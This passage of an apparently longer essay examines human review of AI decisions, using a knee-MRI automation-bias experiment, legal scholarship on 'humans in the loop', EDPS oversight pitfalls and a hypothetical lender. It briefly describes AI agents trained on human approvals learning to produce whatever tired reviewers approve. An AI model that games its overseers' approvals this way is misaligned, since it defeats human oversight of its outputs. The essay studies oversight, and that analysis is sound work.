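In one laboratory experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals checked 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read the scans once with an AI's diagnosis and once without it, in random order and two weeks apart. The screen showed how confident the AI was, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on it when its confidence was low.

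With the AI's help, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. They still made 290 mistakes. In 132 of these (45.5%), they had been right without the AI but were wrong after seeing its incorrect diagnosis, which the researchers attributed to automation bias. None of the 20 clinicians they interviewed afterwards thought the AI had misled them.

The 45.5% figure is a share of the few mistakes that remained, so it sounds worse than it is. Across 8,000 readings, the AI misled clinicians 132 times and corrected them 833 times. The published breakdown implies that the AI alone was right about 91% of the time, so clinicians and the AI together did better than either alone. Even the specialists improved with the AI, from 96.5% to 98.2%.

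The same breakdown shows when a reviewer adds accuracy. The clinicians reached the right answer in about 67% of the readings where the AI was wrong, and the wrong answer in about 0.7% of those where it was right. In general, review improves accuracy if

c × s > f × (1 − s)

where s is the share of outputs that are wrong, c is the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. For these clinicians, the left side is 6.1% and the right side is 0.6%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time and the clinicians behaved as before, the two sides would be about equal, and review would take time without improving the results.

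How soon software reaches that point depends on the task. AI is now about as accurate as radiologists at detecting this injury, according to a meta-analysis by de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists*. The experiment was also simpler than clinical practice, since the clinicians answered one question about each scan and examined no patients.

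The formula matters for the lender too, because the earlier figures for the lender counted only the 1,000 wrongful refusals that ten-minute reviews catch. If the reviewers also mistakenly approved 1% of the other 99,000 applicants, they would create 990 bad loans, harming both the borrowers and the lender.

Adding a person often makes results worse. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did significantly worse overall than the better of the two alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better than the people and gained accuracy where it wasn't. The less specialised clinicians in the knee experiment were an exception, because the AI was better than they were and they still improved on it. A regulator therefore needs to test whether a reviewer helps with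 the particular task.

One way to reduce automation bias is to hide the system's output when it is likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated in a simulation that withholding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would have prevented 42% of the misled readings and lost only 3% of the corrections. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaborative performance* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar method for clinical predictions that are less accurate for some groups of patients. The lender could use this method by giving its reviewers borderline applications without a score.

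### The MABA-MABA trap

A system that combines software with a human reviewer can just as easily be slow, biased and inflexible as fast, consistent and flexible. It also fails in new ways, because each part affects what the other does. Legislators tend to assume that the combination will have the speed and consistency of software and the flexibility of people. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls this the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at".

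The main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. An instrument showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Working from this information, the staff took actions that uncovered the core, which can look like human error. A loan reviewer whose screen shows the wrong income is in a similar position, and more time or authority won't help.

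Crootof and colleagues recommend learning from railways, nuclear plants and medical devices, where regulators treat the person and the machine as one system. American rules in these industries include the following:

- Designers of train-control systems must give operators active tasks and feedback, which helps them stay alert.
- Nuclear plants must design their control rooms around what engineers know about human error, and operators generally can't work more than 16 hours in any 24.
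- Makers of many medical devices are expected to test them on people like the eventual users, under realistic conditions, before selling them.

A legislature could adapt these rules for lending by making providers test their screens on working loan officers and by limiting how many cases officers review in a shift. But these industries also learn from accidents that everyone can see. A wrongly refused loan applicant goes elsewhere, so the lender rarely finds out that its reviewer made a mistake.

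### Nine jobs for one reviewer

Crootof and colleagues also want legislators to specify the person's purpose. They describe nine roles, which often overlap. The last column of this table applies each role to the lender.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Does it need a person in every refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuitable for the case | Only if review improves the results |
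| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | No, a supervisor can do this |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that people can accept or dispute | No, if someone can explain a refusal on request |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person | Yes, on the strictest view of dignity |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | No, a director can do this |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about automation | No, a symbolic reviewer is enough |
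| Friction | Slow the system down | Yes, if the aim is to slow every refusal |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a human | Yes, but the person need not examine anything |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | No, only for those who need help |

Legislators usually want human reviewers to correct mistakes, and Michigan's unemployment agency shows that review can help without being enough. The agency used software to accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations nobody had reviewed were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed, but the reviewers probably helped a lot. Even with review, an agency that gets 44% of its accusations wrong needs to fix its software or switch it off.

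### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions use personal data, listed 12 mistaken assumptions about oversight in September 2025. They fall into three groups:

- About the technology: that a system will meet only the conditions its designers planned for, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- About people and machines together: that automation doesn't influence human judgment, that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it, that the supervisor has the authority to disagree, that the combination works better, that the supervisor has usable tools for overriding the system, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a bad system.
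- About people: that they know what to do, are able to do it and intend to protect those affected.

A lender can't assume that showing reviewers the reasons for a score will make them more critical of it. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations about antidepressants did more damage when they came with easily understood explanations. Explanations can help in other settings, and the EDPS recommends them alongside its warning.

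The assumption about intentions matters most for the lender. The EDPS describes recruitment and lending experiments that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Some saw recommendations from an AI designed to be fairer, and others from one that discriminated. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer with plenty of time and information can therefore still approve biased refusals, because they think that is what the lender wants.

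### Losing the skill to review

A competent reviewer may not stay competent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task by themselves, weakens the skills needed for oversight.

1. The agent does the work, so the person gets less practice at it.
2. The agent produces more than anyone can check, so the person relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
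3. The agent rarely needs correcting, so the person stops paying close attention and is least prepared when a serious error occurs.
4. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions, which then learn to produce whatever tired people approve.

The evidence for the first three steps comes from older research on automation, early experiments and programmers' accounts of their own work. The fourth step is mostly a prediction. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people have to authorise while the agent is running.

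The lender's reviewers could lose their skills in the same way, even though its model isn't an agent. Someone who has spent five years confirming scores may no longer be able to assess an application alone. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers do some cases without AI, rotate between tasks and record their own view before they see the software's. They also suggest tracking review times and how often reviewers disagree with the software. They acknowledge that this tracking is workplace surveillance, and that the measurements become less useful once staff know about them.

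### The case for letting the reviewer go

Suppose the lender tests its reviewers and finds that they spoil as many decisions as they correct. Ten-minute reviews would cost €667,000 a year without making the decisions more accurate. Applicants would wait longer and borrowers would probably pay slightly more, although the lender could tell everyone it refuses that a person checked their case. It could instead spend €53,000 on careful reviews for the 4,000 people who complain, and some of the remaining money on better data. Crootof and colleagues cite a proposal by the law professor Orly Lobel to go further and prohibit people from intervening in cases where they would add error and bias.

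This is a good argument if the lender's test is reliable, but testing refusals is hard because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a small random sample of them and see how many repay, which would be expensive but much cheaper than reviewing everyone. The lender should have to produce this evidence, since it holds the data and keeps the savings.

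Supporters of human review have three replies that don't depend on accuracy. The first is dignity. On the strong view that Crootof and colleagues describe, using software to make a serious decision about someone treats them as an object, even if the decision is accurate. But this view requires a reviewer who pays attention to the applicant. Approving a decision with a three-second click is no more respectful than sending an automatic letter, and it is less honest. On the weaker view, a human reviewer matters because of what they do, such as listening to the applicant or considering unusual circumstances.

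The second reply is contestability, meaning that people who lose a loan or a job should be able to tell their side to someone who can change the result. A right to human review on request achieves this for those who use it, but Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to ask, and that the harm has already happened by the time anyone does. A two-week delay may be tolerable for someone refused a loan, but it is much worse for someone in a police cell, so the case for review before the decision is stronger when someone may be detained.

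The third reply is that somebody should be accountable, but the nearest person often gets blamed for other people's choices. In 2017 the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. A confusing steering display had contributed to the accident, but the Navy charged the captain with homicide. According to Crootof and colleagues, nobody responsible for the technology is known to have faced consequences. Researchers call such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the person protects the system by absorbing the blame for it. Accountability is therefore a better reason to name the director who chose the system than to employ a clerk to review its decisions.

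These replies usually justify having a person somewhere in the process, but less often in every case. A legislature could reasonably let the lender drop its reviewers for ordinary refusals if good tests show they bring no benefit, as long as applicants can still reach a real reviewer and a named director is accountable for the system. The case for removing reviewers is much weaker if the decision needs discretion, or if the harm would come before anyone could appeal.

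### Information, authority, time and caseload

Most basically, a legally required reviewer needs information about the case. The clinicians in the knee experiment could correct the AI because they had the scans and the patients' histories. People also tend to agree with the software if they see its answer before making their own decision. Green cites evidence that recording a preliminary decision first can improve the results.

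Reviewers also need authority that their managers respect. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could formally change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too many cases and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A lender that pays reviewers by the number of cases they clear would also discourage them from overruling the model, even if its policy allows it.

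The time a reviewer needs depends on the task. With the AI's help, the clinicians spent about nine seconds on each scan and still corrected most of the AI's mistakes. Nine seconds would be far too little for a reviewer comparing bank statements with an applicant's explanation of a gap in their income.

A light caseload doesn't guarantee attention, because people find it hard to watch for rare events. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each refusal sees about 48 a day. If one refusal in 100 is wrong, the reviewer sees an error about every two days. If better software cuts the rate to one in 1,000, the reviewer sees about one a month. Weapons in luggage are also rare, so some airports use software that projects fictional threats onto X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught them. The planted applications in the rewritten Rule A work in a similar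 way, but an annual test only measures whether reviewers are alert. To keep them alert, the lender would need to plant cases every week.
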